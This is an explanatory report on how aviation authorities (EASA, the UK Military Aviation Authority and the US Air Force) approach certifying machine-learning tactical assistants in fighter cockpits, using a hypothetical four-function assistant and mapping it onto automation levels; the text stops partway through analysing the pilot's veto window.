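# Certifying AI Assistants in Combat Aircraft Cockpits

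## What is a cockpit assistant, and what does it mean to certify one?

A cockpit assistant is software that gathers information, weighs options or handles the aircraft for a pilot. Simple assistants have flown for decades. An autopilot holds an altitude, and a collision-avoidance system in an airliner calls for a climb when another aircraft comes too close. Those systems follow rules written by programmers. A newer kind of assistant contains a trained model, a mathematical function whose behaviour comes from examples. An assistant of this newer kind is called a tactical assistant when it informs, advises or acts for the pilot of a combat aircraft in a fight.

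Certifying a cockpit assistant means convincing an aviation authority, with evidence, that the aircraft carrying it meets a stated set of safety requirements. Authorities developed their methods for software that people write line by line, and they are still working out what should count as evidence for software that learns its behavior from data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which regulates civil aviation in the EU, has published a series of documents on that question. EASA has no authority over military aircraft, so these documents apply to a fighter only by analogy.

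### An assistant with four functions

One constructed example serves throughout; it copies no existing product. A single-seat fighter carries radar and other sensors, and its mission computer merges their readings into tracks. A track is the running estimate of where one object is and how it is moving. The assistant takes in the tracks and the fighter's own speed, height and fuel, and it has four functions:

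- (a) It highlights the track that threatens the fighter most.
- (b) It recommends a manoeuvre, for instance a hard descending turn.
- (c) It flies that manoeuvre when the pilot accepts.
- (d) It starts an evasive manoeuvre unless the pilot stops it.

The same trained model could be used in (b), (c) and (d). Suppose it proposes a descending turn to escape a missile that does not exist. Under (b), the aircraft turns only if the pilot notices the advice, believes it and moves the stick. Under (c), the pilot only has to press a button. Under (d), the aircraft turns if the pilot does nothing. The model's error is the same in each case, so an authority has to examine how the model's output reaches the flight path as well as the model itself. EASA's classification of AI systems into levels is based largely on how decisions are divided between person and machine.

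Civil aviation has some real counterparts, mostly near the advisory end. In September 2026, AVweb reported on FOR-DEC AI, a Kairós Aeroespacial cockpit system that helps a crew organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. The use cases in EASA's Concept Paper on machine learning include a function that suggests radio frequencies and an automatic taxiing system studied with Boeing.

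Kairós stresses that the pilot remains the decision-maker, but this does not settle whether the assistant is safe. EASA (2026) warned in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation directors that operators may trust AI outputs too much or too little, and that merely placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

### How a trained model comes about, and what it does in flight

The developers of function (a) might choose a small neural network. For each track, the network receives 20 numbers, such as distance, closing speed and the angle at which the other aircraft is pointing. It multiplies them by weights, adds the products, passes each sum through a simple curve, and repeats this in a second layer. The final output is one number, a threat score. With two inner layers of 64 units each, this network has 5,569 adjustable numbers, called parameters. Networks in practical use are often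 far larger.

Training is the search for good values of those parameters. The developers collect N examples, each pairing a description of a track, xᵢ, with the score it ought to receive, yᵢ, which might come from experienced pilots or from the outcome of a simulated engagement. An optimisation program then tries to make the average error small:

L(θ) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, f(xᵢ; θ) is the score the network computes, and ℓ is a penalty that grows with the distance between that score and the right one. The program calculates which way to move each parameter to reduce L, shifts them all a little, and repeats this many thousands of times, so no person chooses the value of any individual parameter.

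Learning from examples with known answers in this way is called supervised learning. It suits threat scores better than manoeuvres, because a turning fight may have no agreed right answer to copy. Developers of (b), (c) and (d) might instead use reinforcement learning, in which the model flies simulated engagements and is rewarded for good outcomes. The choice affects certification because EASA addressed the two techniques in its guidance at different times.

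The developers fix θ before flight and load the frozen model into the aircraft's computer, where it only evaluates f on fresh sensor data, many times a second. The model doesn't learn from its sorties, so if it performs badly against a new type of aircraft, it will perform just as badly the next time unless someone retrains it on the ground and installs the new version.

A small L alone shows only that the model's error is low on the N examples, but the pilot also needs it to be low on tracks that were not in any data set. *EASA Awaits Industry Feedback* (Aviation Today, 2021) quotes EASA as saying that the main challenge is to guarantee that training on sampled data will carry over to operational data that was not used in training. EASA responded with a new concept, learning assurance, which means planned evidence about the data, the training and the testing.

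### What an approval consists of

Airworthiness is an aircraft's fitness to fly without unacceptable risk to its crew or to people on the ground. In EU civil aviation, the governing regulation makes certification the primary method of verifying compliance (Stoppa, 2025, *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems*).

A type certificate is the authority's finding that a design, such as that of an airliner model, meets the requirements that apply to it. Each aircraft built to the design then gets its own certificate of airworthiness. The certification basis is the list of requirements for a given project. It starts from the published standards in force when the manufacturer applies, and the authority adds special conditions where the design has a novel feature that the standards do not cover. A means of compliance is the way the applicant shows that the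 design meets a requirement: a calculation, a laboratory test, a flight test, an inspection, or adherence to a recognised industry standard.

"Certifying the assistant" means that an authority approves a fighter design, or a change to one, that includes the assistant. Software gets no type certificate of its own. If a requirement in the certification basis limits how often a system may endanger the aircraft, the applicant has to show that the whole installation stays within the limit, including the sensors that feed the model and the controls that carry out its commands.

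The usual means of compliance for ordinary avionics software is DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA issued in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE published as ED-12C. Developers begin with what the system must do, for example "warn the crew when the aircraft is below 500 feet with the landing gear up". They derive software requirements from this, then a design with more detailed requirements, and then the source code. At every step they record links so that a reviewer can trace any requirement to the code that fulfils it, and any piece of code to the requirement that justifies it. They write tests from the requirements and measure which parts of the code the tests exercise. For the most critical software, they must also show that each condition in a decision can independently change the outcome. Code that no test reaches suggests a missing test, a missing requirement or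 code that should not be there. The amount of work rises with the harm a fault could do, and the authority's specialists audit the records.

A neural network can pass these checks without being shown to work correctly. The program that runs it is a short set of loops that multiply and add. Developers can write requirements for it, trace them and test them, and passing a single track through the network will exercise nearly every line. Test coverage is then almost complete, but the tests have shown hardly anything about whether the scores are right, because the network's behaviour depends on its 5,569 numbers. DO-178C calls files of numbers that steer a program parameter data items, and it requires developers to verify that each file is correct. They can check every entry in a table of runway lengths against a survey, but there is no requirement that defines the correct value of a single weight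 in a network.

EASA states the same difficulty more mildly, saying that the behaviour of such systems may be hard to describe fully by passing requirements down from level to level, and is inseparable from the data and the learning process. One way to avoid this difficulty is to rely less on machine learning. EASA notes in the Concept Paper that aviation's high safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based AI, in which people write the rules.

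### EASA's documents and their legal weight

None of EASA's four main documents on AI is law. Parliament and Council adopt the EU's basic regulation on civil aviation, No 2018/1139, and the Commission adopts more detailed binding regulations under it, including No 748/2012 on initial airworthiness, which governs type certificates. EASA drafts changes to the Commission's regulations and submits them as opinions. On its own, it can issue only non-binding specifications, guidance and acceptable means of compliance, which are recognised ways of meeting a rule that leave an applicant free to propose another.

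The Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0 of May 2023 is an action plan for what EASA intends to research and regulate, and it places no requirements on manufacturers. Waller's presentation for the agency, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, gives 2024–2027 as the dates of the current phase, the "consolidation" of earlier exploration into rules.

Concept Paper Issue 02, which EASA published on 6 March 2024, has much more technical content. Its 283 pages include objectives for machine learning that assists people (Level 1) or works in a team with them (Level 2). EASA states that the paper "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance" and that nothing in it guarantees an approval. However, EASA may refer to the material in a Certification Review Item, a document that records how the agency and an applicant will treat a particular issue in one project. An applicant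 could therefore have to address an objective that is not binding in general.

NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment dated 10 November 2025, is the first draft of actual regulatory material. According to EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, the agency uses these notices to collect views before it issues opinions and decisions. NPA 2025-07 contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, with means of compliance and guidance, and responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. EASA expects the material to maintain the current level of safety. Applicants do not have to follow it while it remains a proposal.

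The specifications are also generic. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned a second notice for 2026 to incorporate the general framework into the regulations of individual aviation domains. This second step is the important one for a cockpit assistant because it would connect the specifications to aircraft certification. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the whole rulemaking task, lists the initial airworthiness regulation first among those to be amended.

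Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 followed on 3 June 2026. EASA (2026) describes it as the last concept paper planned in the roadmap. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic (rule-based) AI and Level 3 advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. Of the three technical documents, only this one covers reinforcement learning, which developers of the manoeuvring functions might well choose. It also has the least legal weight of the three, because it is a consultation draft and even the final version would not be binding. The terms of reference tie the proposed rules to Issue 02, so the rules do not automatically cover what Issue 03 adds.

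### Where the rules stood in September 2026

The timetable in EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) divides the rulemaking into four parts:

| Part of the task | Public consultation | EASA opinion | Commission rules | EASA decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General framework responding to the AI Act | Late 2025 | Not applicable | Not applicable | 2027 |
| Generic means of compliance and guidance | Third quarter of 2025 | Not applicable | Not applicable | 2027 |
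| Changes to rules in the domains that the AI Act names | First quarter of 2026 | 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Changes in other domains, such as aerodromes | Fourth quarter of 2026 | 2028 | 2028 | Not applicable |

Comments on NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026. On 10 September AVweb reported that EASA's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to those comments, and that EASA had not yet published the second proposal. EASA had planned to begin the second consultation before the end of March, so it was more than five months late. An opinion in 2026 and Commission rules in 2027 now look optimistic, though EASA may shorten the later steps.

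A final Issue 03 had not appeared either. Its comment period ended on 12 August, and EASA still listed it as a proposed issue in the paper for the directors' conference of 7–11 September.

A civil manufacturer with something like function (a) would therefore have to work from the existing airworthiness rules, with Issue 02 as a guide to what EASA is likely to ask and a Certification Review Item to settle the details. A separate EASA task on a regulatory framework for advanced flight-deck technologies, or "smart cockpits", might have helped, but EASA's 2026 plan lists it as on hold.

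## Which authorities and rules cover learned software in combat aircraft?

National military authorities approve combat aircraft, each under its own country's rules. EASA's rules on learned software are unfinished, and they would not bind a fighter manufacturer even if they were complete. The British authority and the US Air Force have both published guidance on learned software, but each text is only a few pages long and neither is binding.

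### The exclusions in EU law

Article 2(3)(a) of the basic regulation, reproduced online in EASA's *Article 1* (2018), excludes aircraft and their equipment "while carrying out military, customs, police" or similar activities for a member state. The exclusion depends on what the aircraft is doing, and it also covers the people and organisations involved. Member states must still ensure that such flights show due regard to the regulation's safety objectives and, where appropriate, that the aircraft stay safely separated from others. An assistant that can start a hard turn by itself, as in function (d), could affect that separation whenever the fighter trains near civil traffic.

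Article 2(6) lets a member state place some or all of its military, police or similar flying under chosen parts of the regulation, including the part on airworthiness, if it considers that those provisions can work for the activity. The state must notify the Commission and EASA of its reasons, and it must change or withdraw the decision if the Commission finds that the provisions cannot work for the activity. Opting in looks feasible for a coastguard patrol aircraft, which flies much as a civil one does. It seems less feasible for a fighter, because the civil requirements assume that the aircraft will not come under fire.

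The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has its own military exclusion. Under Article 2(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 2*, the Act does not apply to AI systems in so far as they are marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers private manufacturers as well as air forces. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety at work, summarises it as covering systems *designed* exclusively for military purposes, but the article refers to marketing and use. According to the end of recital 24, which DATUREX reprints, a civil product falls outside the Act when an air force adopts it, with or without modification. A supplier that sold the same network to a civil customer would still have to consider the Act for that sale.

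artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* contains the legislators' reasons. One is Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to the member states. The other is the special character of defence policy, which is subject to public international law.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It changed other paragraphs of Article 2 but not the military exclusion. Few of the Act's articles apply directly to civil aircraft, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes rules on AI safety components under the basic regulation. The amendment extended this indirect route. Military flying is outside the basic regulation, so the Act does not apply to fighters this way either.

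### How civil guidance reaches military projects

Military authorities nevertheless use civil guidance. The British version of the basic regulation still excludes military flying, but government policy requires the Ministry of Defence to regulate military activities exempt from civil legislation so that safety is, as far as reasonably practicable, at least as good as UK law requires. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (2026), which regulates military flying for the ministry, cites this policy in its work programme for 2026–27. The authority therefore has to know what civil regulators expect in order to match it.

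Within the EU, French, German, Italian and Swedish fighters each come under their own country's authority. Military aviation commonly adapts civil standards, according to *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, a paper that de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart presented for Airbus Defence and Space at a German aerospace congress in 2025. National authorities can also draw on a common European list of military certification criteria, which refers to both civil and military standards.

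The three authors consider a hypothetical neural network that finds the receiving aircraft in a tanker's camera images during automatic refuelling. They start with the civil standard for developing aircraft systems and set requirements for the network. Based on a civil safety assessment, they then assign it development assurance level D, the second lowest of five, because an error would have at most minor consequences. The network must recognise F-15s and F-16s over sea and desert, in clear and cloudy skies. The authors divide the weather requirement into four lighting conditions, from cloudy morning to sunny afternoon, each of which must make up a quarter of the images. They do not have enough real images to meet these requirements, so they add synthetic ones.

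The civil method carries over quite easily here, partly because the receiving aircraft, unlike an enemy aircraft, does not try to hide from the tanker. De Cacqueray and colleagues expect that EASA's specifications may not be enough for military certification, and that new military standards may have to address mission criticality, robustness in combat and ethics. Capdevila Llompart, one of those three researchers, had made a similar point in *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems* (2023), which found that military efforts lagged behind civil ones and named evasive manoeuvres and target identification among the matters that set military systems apart.

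Delgado-Aguilera Jurado, Ortolá Plaza and colleagues at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid propose a method for writing such a standard (*Enhancing Safety in Military Aviation*, 2025). They would first combine DO-178C with an American military handbook, EASA's AI papers and other documents in one draft. They would then compare the draft with one further standard at a time, note overlaps, contradictions and gaps, and revise it. When they compared their draft with an ISO report on trustworthy AI, they found that the draft lacked provisions on updating models and on users who rely too heavily on a system. They also observe that existing AI standards mainly cover supervised learning in systems of lower criticality and autonomy. A tactical assistant that flies the aircraft would fall outside what these standards mainly cover.

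### The British notice of October 2025

The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) is a five-page regulatory notice, MAA/RN/2025/04. The authority's index page for these notices, *MAA regulatory notices (RN)* (2014), describes them as administrative and not as regulatory requirements. The page still listed this notice in August 2026.

The notice covers AI in safety-related systems that influence an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. Functions (c) and (d) of the example are clearly covered because they fly the aircraft. Function (b) probably is too, because a recommended turn influences the flight path through the pilot, and the authority mentions decision-support tools among its reasons for issuing the notice. It is less clear whether the notice covers function (a), which only highlights a threat.

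The Military Aviation Authority treats AI as conceptually like any other way of developing a system, so the result needs enough evidence of the right type to assure it to the required level. However, it acknowledges that AI differs significantly in its low-level requirements and their verification, the same difficulty that the threat-scoring network's 5,569 weights pose for DO-178C. The authority cannot yet prescribe a solution that doesn't rely on protective measures in the system's architecture. It wants applicants to include all the associated risks in the System Safety Case, the structured argument that the aircraft is acceptably safe, along with the uncertainty in any attempt to quantify those risks.

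**Agreeing the approach.** For a certified aircraft, the applicant should raise a Military Certification Review Item (MCRI), the military counterpart of the civil document described earlier, and obtain the authority's agreement to it. For the example, an MCRI might set out which functions use the trained model, what data and tests will support it, and which conventional software will limit its effects. The Military Aviation Authority lists four sources that applicants may consider when they draft one:

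- EASA's AI Roadmap, with a footnote to Concept Paper Issue 02.
- AMLAS, a University of York method for building a safety case around machine learning.
- The process standard for aeronautical AI that EUROCAE and the American body SAE are writing together. Its first version will concentrate on offline supervised learning, according to de Cacqueray and colleagues.
- A set of assurance objectives for autonomous systems from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional group.

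None of the four is a military standard. The notice also came out a month before EASA's NPA 2025-07 and eight months before the proposed Issue 03, so an applicant who follows the footnote will find nothing there on reinforcement learning.

**Learning method and frozen models.** The authority recommends that early applications use "the most appropriate training methods" and gives supervised learning on large, high-quality datasets as its example. The model should then stay fixed while engineers integrate it and pilots use it, within a defined operational design domain. This suits function (a). Developers who trained the manoeuvring functions by reinforcement learning would not break a rule, but they would have to justify the choice in the MCRI with less guidance to follow.

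The architecture should reduce the AI's criticality as far as practicable. One way is to add safety monitors, developed with traditional techniques, that limit what the whole system can do. For instance, if a monitor reliably stopped any manoeuvre that would take the fighter too low, a bad output from the model could no longer fly the aircraft into the ground, and less demanding evidence would be needed for the model on that point.

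The authority defines adaptive systems as those that can adjust their behaviour from real-time feedback. It does not ban them from safety-related functions, but it expects them to bring "significant certification challenges" there until the assurance of such technology is better understood. For uncrewed aircraft that do not need full certification, it suggests that safety nets, manual overrides, "kill" switches or operating restrictions may have to make up for the missing assurance.

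**Performance compared with what the AI replaces.** Developers must define performance targets for the operating context and show that the AI meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. If the AI supplements or replaces existing software or a human decision, they must also consider whether the old targets are still acceptable. If so, showing performance that is "Globally At Least Equivalent" to them may be appropriate. The authority offers this as an option, which is weaker than a general rule that AI must be at least as good as what it replaces.

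Applying it to function (b) would take some work, because a pilot's choice of manoeuvre does not normally come with a numerical target. Suppose that pilots in a simulator fly a dangerously low turn in one of every 1,000 engagements, and that the authority accepts this rate as the target. If the assistant makes no such error in n independent and representative trials, its developers can claim an error rate below p with 95% confidence once

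(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For p = 0.001, n is 2,995 trials, and a single error would raise the requirement to more than 4,700. These trials would cover only one kind of error, but the word "globally" suggests that the comparison should cover the system's overall performance.

The Military Aviation Authority considers it infeasible to test AI, like other complex electronics and software, in all foreseeable operating conditions, so testing cannot replace a disciplined development process. If an applicant cannot show compliance because suitable AI standards do not exist, the safety case must still be supported by evidence from trials, tests and analysis. The operator must also keep looking for evidence in service that contradicts the safety case, and the design must allow for anomalous behaviour.

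### What JSP 936 adds

JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, is a Ministry of Defence publication about AI across the armed forces. The Military Aviation Authority relies on it in three places in its aviation notice, including for the definition of "AI". The Authority also refers applicants to the section on requirements in JSP 936 when they explain how hazard analysis, data, training and testing combine to show that the system behaves as its users need.

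The third link goes furthest beyond ordinary airworthiness. Systems likely to affect airworthiness should show appropriate consideration of the ministry's five ethical principles for AI: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The authority considers reliability particularly relevant to air safety and bases its demand for performance targets on it. A tactical assistant could meet that demand and still raise questions under the other four principles, such as who is responsible when a pilot accepts a bad recommendation.

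### What changed from the 2024 notice

The current notice replaced the Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (2024), a two-page document that gave applicants much less guidance. It did not mention MCRIs, supervised learning, fixed models, safety monitors or equivalent performance. Its advice, which the current notice retains, was to keep using the existing assurance principles and to contact the authority early.

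The authority also widened the scope, from "safety critical" systems with a *direct* influence on the flight path in 2024 to "safety-related" systems with *an* influence on it in the 2025 text. A manufacturer could have argued under the older wording that function (b) was out of scope because the pilot moves the stick, but that argument is now much weaker.

In 2024 the Military Aviation Authority called AI "inherently non-deterministic" and required reliability, robustness and fail-safe modes in proportion to the possible failure conditions. The newer notice drops that description and attributes the difficulty to requirements and verification. The authority also said in 2024 that it was working with industry and operators on a comprehensive suite of standards, but in 2025 it promised only more guidance as needed and directed applicants to standards that others were writing. It confirmed this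 direction in May 2026, when it announced plans for further guidance on AI and autonomy. It expects this guidance to be advisory, without new regulation, and in line with the broader approaches of EASA and the UK's Civil Aviation Authority.

### The US Air Force advisory of 2022

The US Air Force (USAF) approves its own aircraft. Its Technical Airworthiness Authority issues a Military Type Certificate for a design that substantially complies with its certification basis. Under USAF guidance, a serious or high risk of catastrophic or critical severity counts as evidence that the design does not comply.

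The certification basis starts with MIL-HDBK-516C, a Department of Defense handbook of airworthiness criteria from December 2014. Section 15 covers computer systems and software. The program office, which manages an aircraft's development, tailors the handbook to that aircraft by selecting the criteria that apply and deciding what standard each one sets and how to show compliance.

*Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality*, USAF advisory AA-22-02 of 26 October 2022, covers this tailoring. The Air Force uses the term "complex functions" for software, including neural networks, that relies on adaptive and learning algorithms instead of pre-programmed behaviour. Such software typically does not meet all the verification expectations for Section 15, because it can behave non-deterministically and the usual tests and analyses may not verify it to the necessary level.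 Program offices may therefore have to develop specific architectures and a tailored set of standards and methods of compliance.

For function (d), a program office would go through the Section 15 criteria, identify the expectations that the trained model cannot meet, and propose replacements. The USAF does not specify what replacements would be acceptable. It recommends only that the office involve USAF experts early, while the architecture can still change. USAF's *Airworthiness Advisories* explains that documents like this one exist to increase awareness of technical issues in flight safety.

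The advisory applies only where learned software supports a safety-critical function. It would not apply to function (a) if a program office classed that function as purely mission-critical, meaning that its failure could lead to the loss of the mission but not the aircraft. That distinction is hard to make in combat, because an undetected missile can lead to the loss of both.

AA-22-02 is four years old and predates EASA's Issue 02 and both British notices, so it does not account for their methods. The Air Force does not appear to have published a successor. The advisory applies to every version of MIL-HDBK-516, so a new edition of the handbook would not by itself make the advisory obsolete.

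### The guidance compared

| | Military Aviation Authority, 2024 (replaced) | Military Aviation Authority, 2025 | USAF, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning method | No preference | Supervised learning as an example for early applications | No preference |
| Adaptation in service | No specific advice | Fixed models for early applications; caution about adaptive systems in safety-related functions | No separate advice; adaptive algorithms count as "complex functions" |
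| Monitors | Fail-safe modes, but no mention of monitors | Conventionally developed safety monitors as a way to reduce criticality | "Specific architectures", without details |
| Evidence | Reliability and robustness in proportion to failure conditions; trials and tests where standards are lacking | An approach agreed through an MCRI; performance targets, a safety case, verification and monitoring in service | Tailored MIL-HDBK-516C standards and methods of compliance, after early talks with Air Force experts |

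## Where would a tactical assistant fall in the EASA levels?

By analogy with EASA's civil examples, function (a), which highlights a threat, belongs in Level 1A, and function (b), which recommends a manoeuvre, belongs in Level 1B. Function (c), which flies the manoeuvre once the pilot accepts it, fits Level 2A best, though one of EASA's examples supports 1B. Function (d), which acts unless the pilot stops it, belongs in Level 2B, or in 3A if the pilot cannot break off the manoeuvre in time. No authority has made or endorsed these classifications. A fighter manufacturer could use them in an MCRI to explain how it has divided the work between pilot and machine.

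### What the older scales measure

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale in 1978, in a study of people operating underwater robots from a distance. They wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not, according to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*. Their original table filled three pages, and later writers usually condense it to ten levels:

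1. The human does everything without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always informs the human afterwards.
8. The computer acts and informs the human only on request.
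9. The computer acts and determines for itself whether to inform the human.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the human.

The steps measure different things. From levels 2 to 4 the computer narrows the choice, at 5 and 6 the form of consent changes, and from 7 to 9 only what the human finds out changes. A pilot would hardly notice the difference between 8 and 9 during a six-second turn, but the difference between 5 and 6 determines what the aircraft does if the pilot does nothing. Still, a scale with steps improves on the old argument over whether pilots and controllers should stay "in the loop". SKYbrary, an online library on aviation safety, treats that argument as a question of which level of automation to use.

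*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaced the single scale with a separate scale for each of four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A fighter with only function (a) would have a lot of automation in the first two stages and none in the last two. A simple autopilot has the opposite profile, because the pilot chooses the altitude and the machine holds it.

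British defence researchers developed a scale specifically for combat pilots. PACT, short for Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks, came out of a research programme on decision support in fast jets, the Cognitive Cockpit. It has six levels:

| PACT level | What the computer may do | What remains for the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 0, commanded | Nothing on its own initiative | Everything |
| 1, at call | Advise when the pilot asks | Asking, deciding and acting |
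| 2, advisory | Advise without being asked | Deciding and acting |
| 3, in support | Advise, and act if the pilot authorises it | Authorising each action |
| 4, direct support | Act unless the pilot revokes the action | Revoking |
| 5, automatic | Act | Monitoring and interrupting |

Under PACT, the pilot agrees in advance which level will apply to each task. Before take-off, a pilot might set the release of decoy flares to level 5, evasive turns to level 3 and the choice of route home to level 2. These settings form a contract between pilot and machine, so a PACT level reflects what the pilot permits the software to do as well as what it can do. The same software can operate at level 2 for a cautious pilot and at level 4 for another.

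### The objection to levels

In July 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* that the department stop using levels of autonomy. The board had found that the levels gave designers little help. It argued that they draw attention to the computer, when designers should focus on how the computer and operator work together. It also pointed out that a system performs several functions at once, that the work is divided differently in each, and that this division changes during a mission. The board proposed a framework in which designers state which decisions the human makes and which the computer makes, at each phase and for each person involved.

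Human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a position paper by David Kaber, doubt that frameworks that sort automation into levels predict how people and automation will perform together or help anyone design or operate a highly automated system.

One reply is that Sheridan and Verplank never intended their levels as design guidance. This defends the 1978 scale but not its successor, which Parasuraman and colleagues did offer as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. Another reply is that experimenters need something to vary between full manual control and full automation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) used a taxonomy of levels in this way. It focused on intermediate levels, which other researchers had proposed as a means of keeping operators involved.

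EASA uses levels for a different purpose, which is to help determine how many of its objectives an applicant must meet. It describes its classification as "merely" a generic and consistent reference for all aviation domains. A regulator needs a way to sort applications before the detailed work starts, and a coarse one may be good enough. However, the board's point about several functions at once still applies, because EASA's scheme gives a whole system one level.

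### EASA's levels and the boundaries between them

EASA built its levels on the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues. From HARVIS, a European research project, it took the distinction between automation that supports a person and automation that does the job itself. It then added authority, meaning the ability to make decisions without needing the other member's approval. In Issue 02 the result is this:

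| EASA level | What the system contributes | Authority of the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Support in acquiring or analysing information | Full |
| 1B, human assistance | Support in making decisions | Full |
| 2A, human-AI cooperation | Directed decisions and automatic action | Full |
| 2B, human-AI collaboration | Supervised automatic decisions and action | Partial |
| 3A, safeguarded advanced automation | Safeguarded automatic decisions and action | Limited, upon alerting |
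| 3B, non-supervised advanced automation | Non-supervised automatic decisions and action | Not applicable |

The adjectives in the middle column have exact meanings. Under *directed* automation, the user can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. Under *supervised* automation, the user can still intervene in every action, but the system makes some decisions relatively independently. A *safeguarding* user oversees the operation and, after an alert, can override selected decisions and actions when safety or security requires it. Under *non-supervised* automation, no user is involved in the operation.

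This table has no Level 0. EASA's conference paper of September 2026 describes one for AI that gathers and analyses information without direct user interaction or a link to decision-making. The boundary between Levels 0 and 1 therefore depends on whether someone works directly with the output.

EASA gives a test for each of the other boundaries:

- Between 1A and 1B, the test is support for a decision. A system in 1A may sort, combine or extrapolate information. It moves to 1B when it helps the user to select a course of action. Two alternatives are enough, such as confirming a suggested radio frequency or correcting it.
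- A system crosses from 1B to 2A when it decides and acts automatically while the user can monitor and override everything. EASA's example is an automatic landing that the pilot can abandon. Level 2A also includes systems that carry out a course of actions after the user has decided on it.
- Between 2A and 2B, the tests are whether the system takes over some authority to decide, shares an understanding of the situation with the user, and can rearrange the division of tasks in real time.
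- Level 2 ends where the user can no longer intervene in every decision "and/or" action. In 3A the user can override the system only where safety demands it, like an operator who supervises several drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert.
- Between 3A and 3B, the only test so far is whether a user is present in the loop.

A system gets a level only if it contains at least one trained model. The applicant should classify it by the high-level tasks that people perform with it, without splitting it into small functions. If several levels apply, the highest one counts, and if in doubt, the applicant should assume the higher level.

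### What happened to "teaming"

In Issue 02, human-AI teaming covers both cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B). In cooperation, the system follows a predefined division of tasks to help the user achieve the user's own goal. In collaboration, the user and the system share a goal and can change their strategy and tasks as they work, so communication becomes essential. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025) reported that human-AI teaming still had this wide meaning when EASA published NPA 2025-07.

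By June 2026 EASA had changed its wording. When it announced Proposed Issue 03, it described Level 2 as "human-AI cooperation and collaboration", even though it was referring to Issue 02, and it used almost the same name in September. Neither text calls Level 2 as a whole "teaming". *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog essay on the draft's opening chapters, reports that "teaming" now refers only to Level 2B.

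If the final version keeps that narrower meaning, a Level 2A function could act on the aircraft without counting as a member of a team. This seems a better use of "teaming", because an assistant that flies one turn on command is more like an autopilot than a colleague. An applicant would also have to check which edition a requirement on "teaming" comes from before deciding whether it applies to function (c).

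### The four functions, one by one

**Function (a), highlighting the most threatening track,** is Level 1A. EASA includes organising incoming information "according to some criteria" in that level, and ranking tracks by threat score is an example. A civil counterpart is a deep neural network that estimates climb and descent rates to give air traffic managers better predictions of an aircraft's path. EASA places it in 1A because it does not suggest any action. Level 0 would be too low for (a) because the pilot looks at the highlighted track and responds to it.

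The function would rise to 1B if the display also indicated what to do about the threat, for instance by marking the track as the next one to attack. Hiding all the tracks with low scores would probably leave it in 1A, because filtering is still a way of organising information. But the pilot would then have a much weaker check on the model, because a dangerous aircraft that it had wrongly given a low score would no longer appear on the display.

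**Function (b), recommending a manoeuvre,** is Level 1B. The assistant offers a course of action, and the pilot decides and moves the stick. Offering only one turn still counts as decision support, because EASA accepts a subset of the possible alternatives and the pilot can always decline.

Under EASA's text, function (c), flying the manoeuvre after the pilot accepts it, could be Level 2A or Level 1B. Level 2A includes automatic implementation of a course of actions "even when the decision is taken by the end user", and EASA's example is an assistant that configures an aircraft for its approach. But EASA puts the radio-frequency function in 1B even if the avionics tune the radio automatically once the pilot has accepted the suggestion. A note in the classification rules is consistent with the radio example, stating that automatic action can occur at Level 1 and is not relevant to the classification.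 But elsewhere in the same document, EASA states that all actions at Level 1 are up to the user.

An evasive turn is more like configuring the aircraft for approach than tuning a radio. Tuning a radio takes one entry, which the pilot can read and correct afterwards, but a hard descending turn takes a series of control movements over several seconds, and the aircraft may have lost thousands of feet by the end. The rule for cases of doubt also leads to 2A.

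A manufacturer might still argue for 1B if the trained model only selects the turn and a conventional autopilot flies it. EASA's classification excludes tasks that belong to subsystems without machine learning, so the model would contribute only the recommendation. The argument works best if the model has no further role once the pilot presses the button. If it keeps tightening or reversing the turn as the missile moves, it is taking part in the action, and 1B no longer describes it.

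**Function (d), acting unless the pilot objects.** The three candidates are 2A, 2B and 3A, and the choice depends on time. Let T be the time from detection of a missile to its arrival, M the time before arrival at which the turn has to begin, and P the time the assistant needs to process the data and display a warning. The pilot then has a veto window of

W = T − M − P

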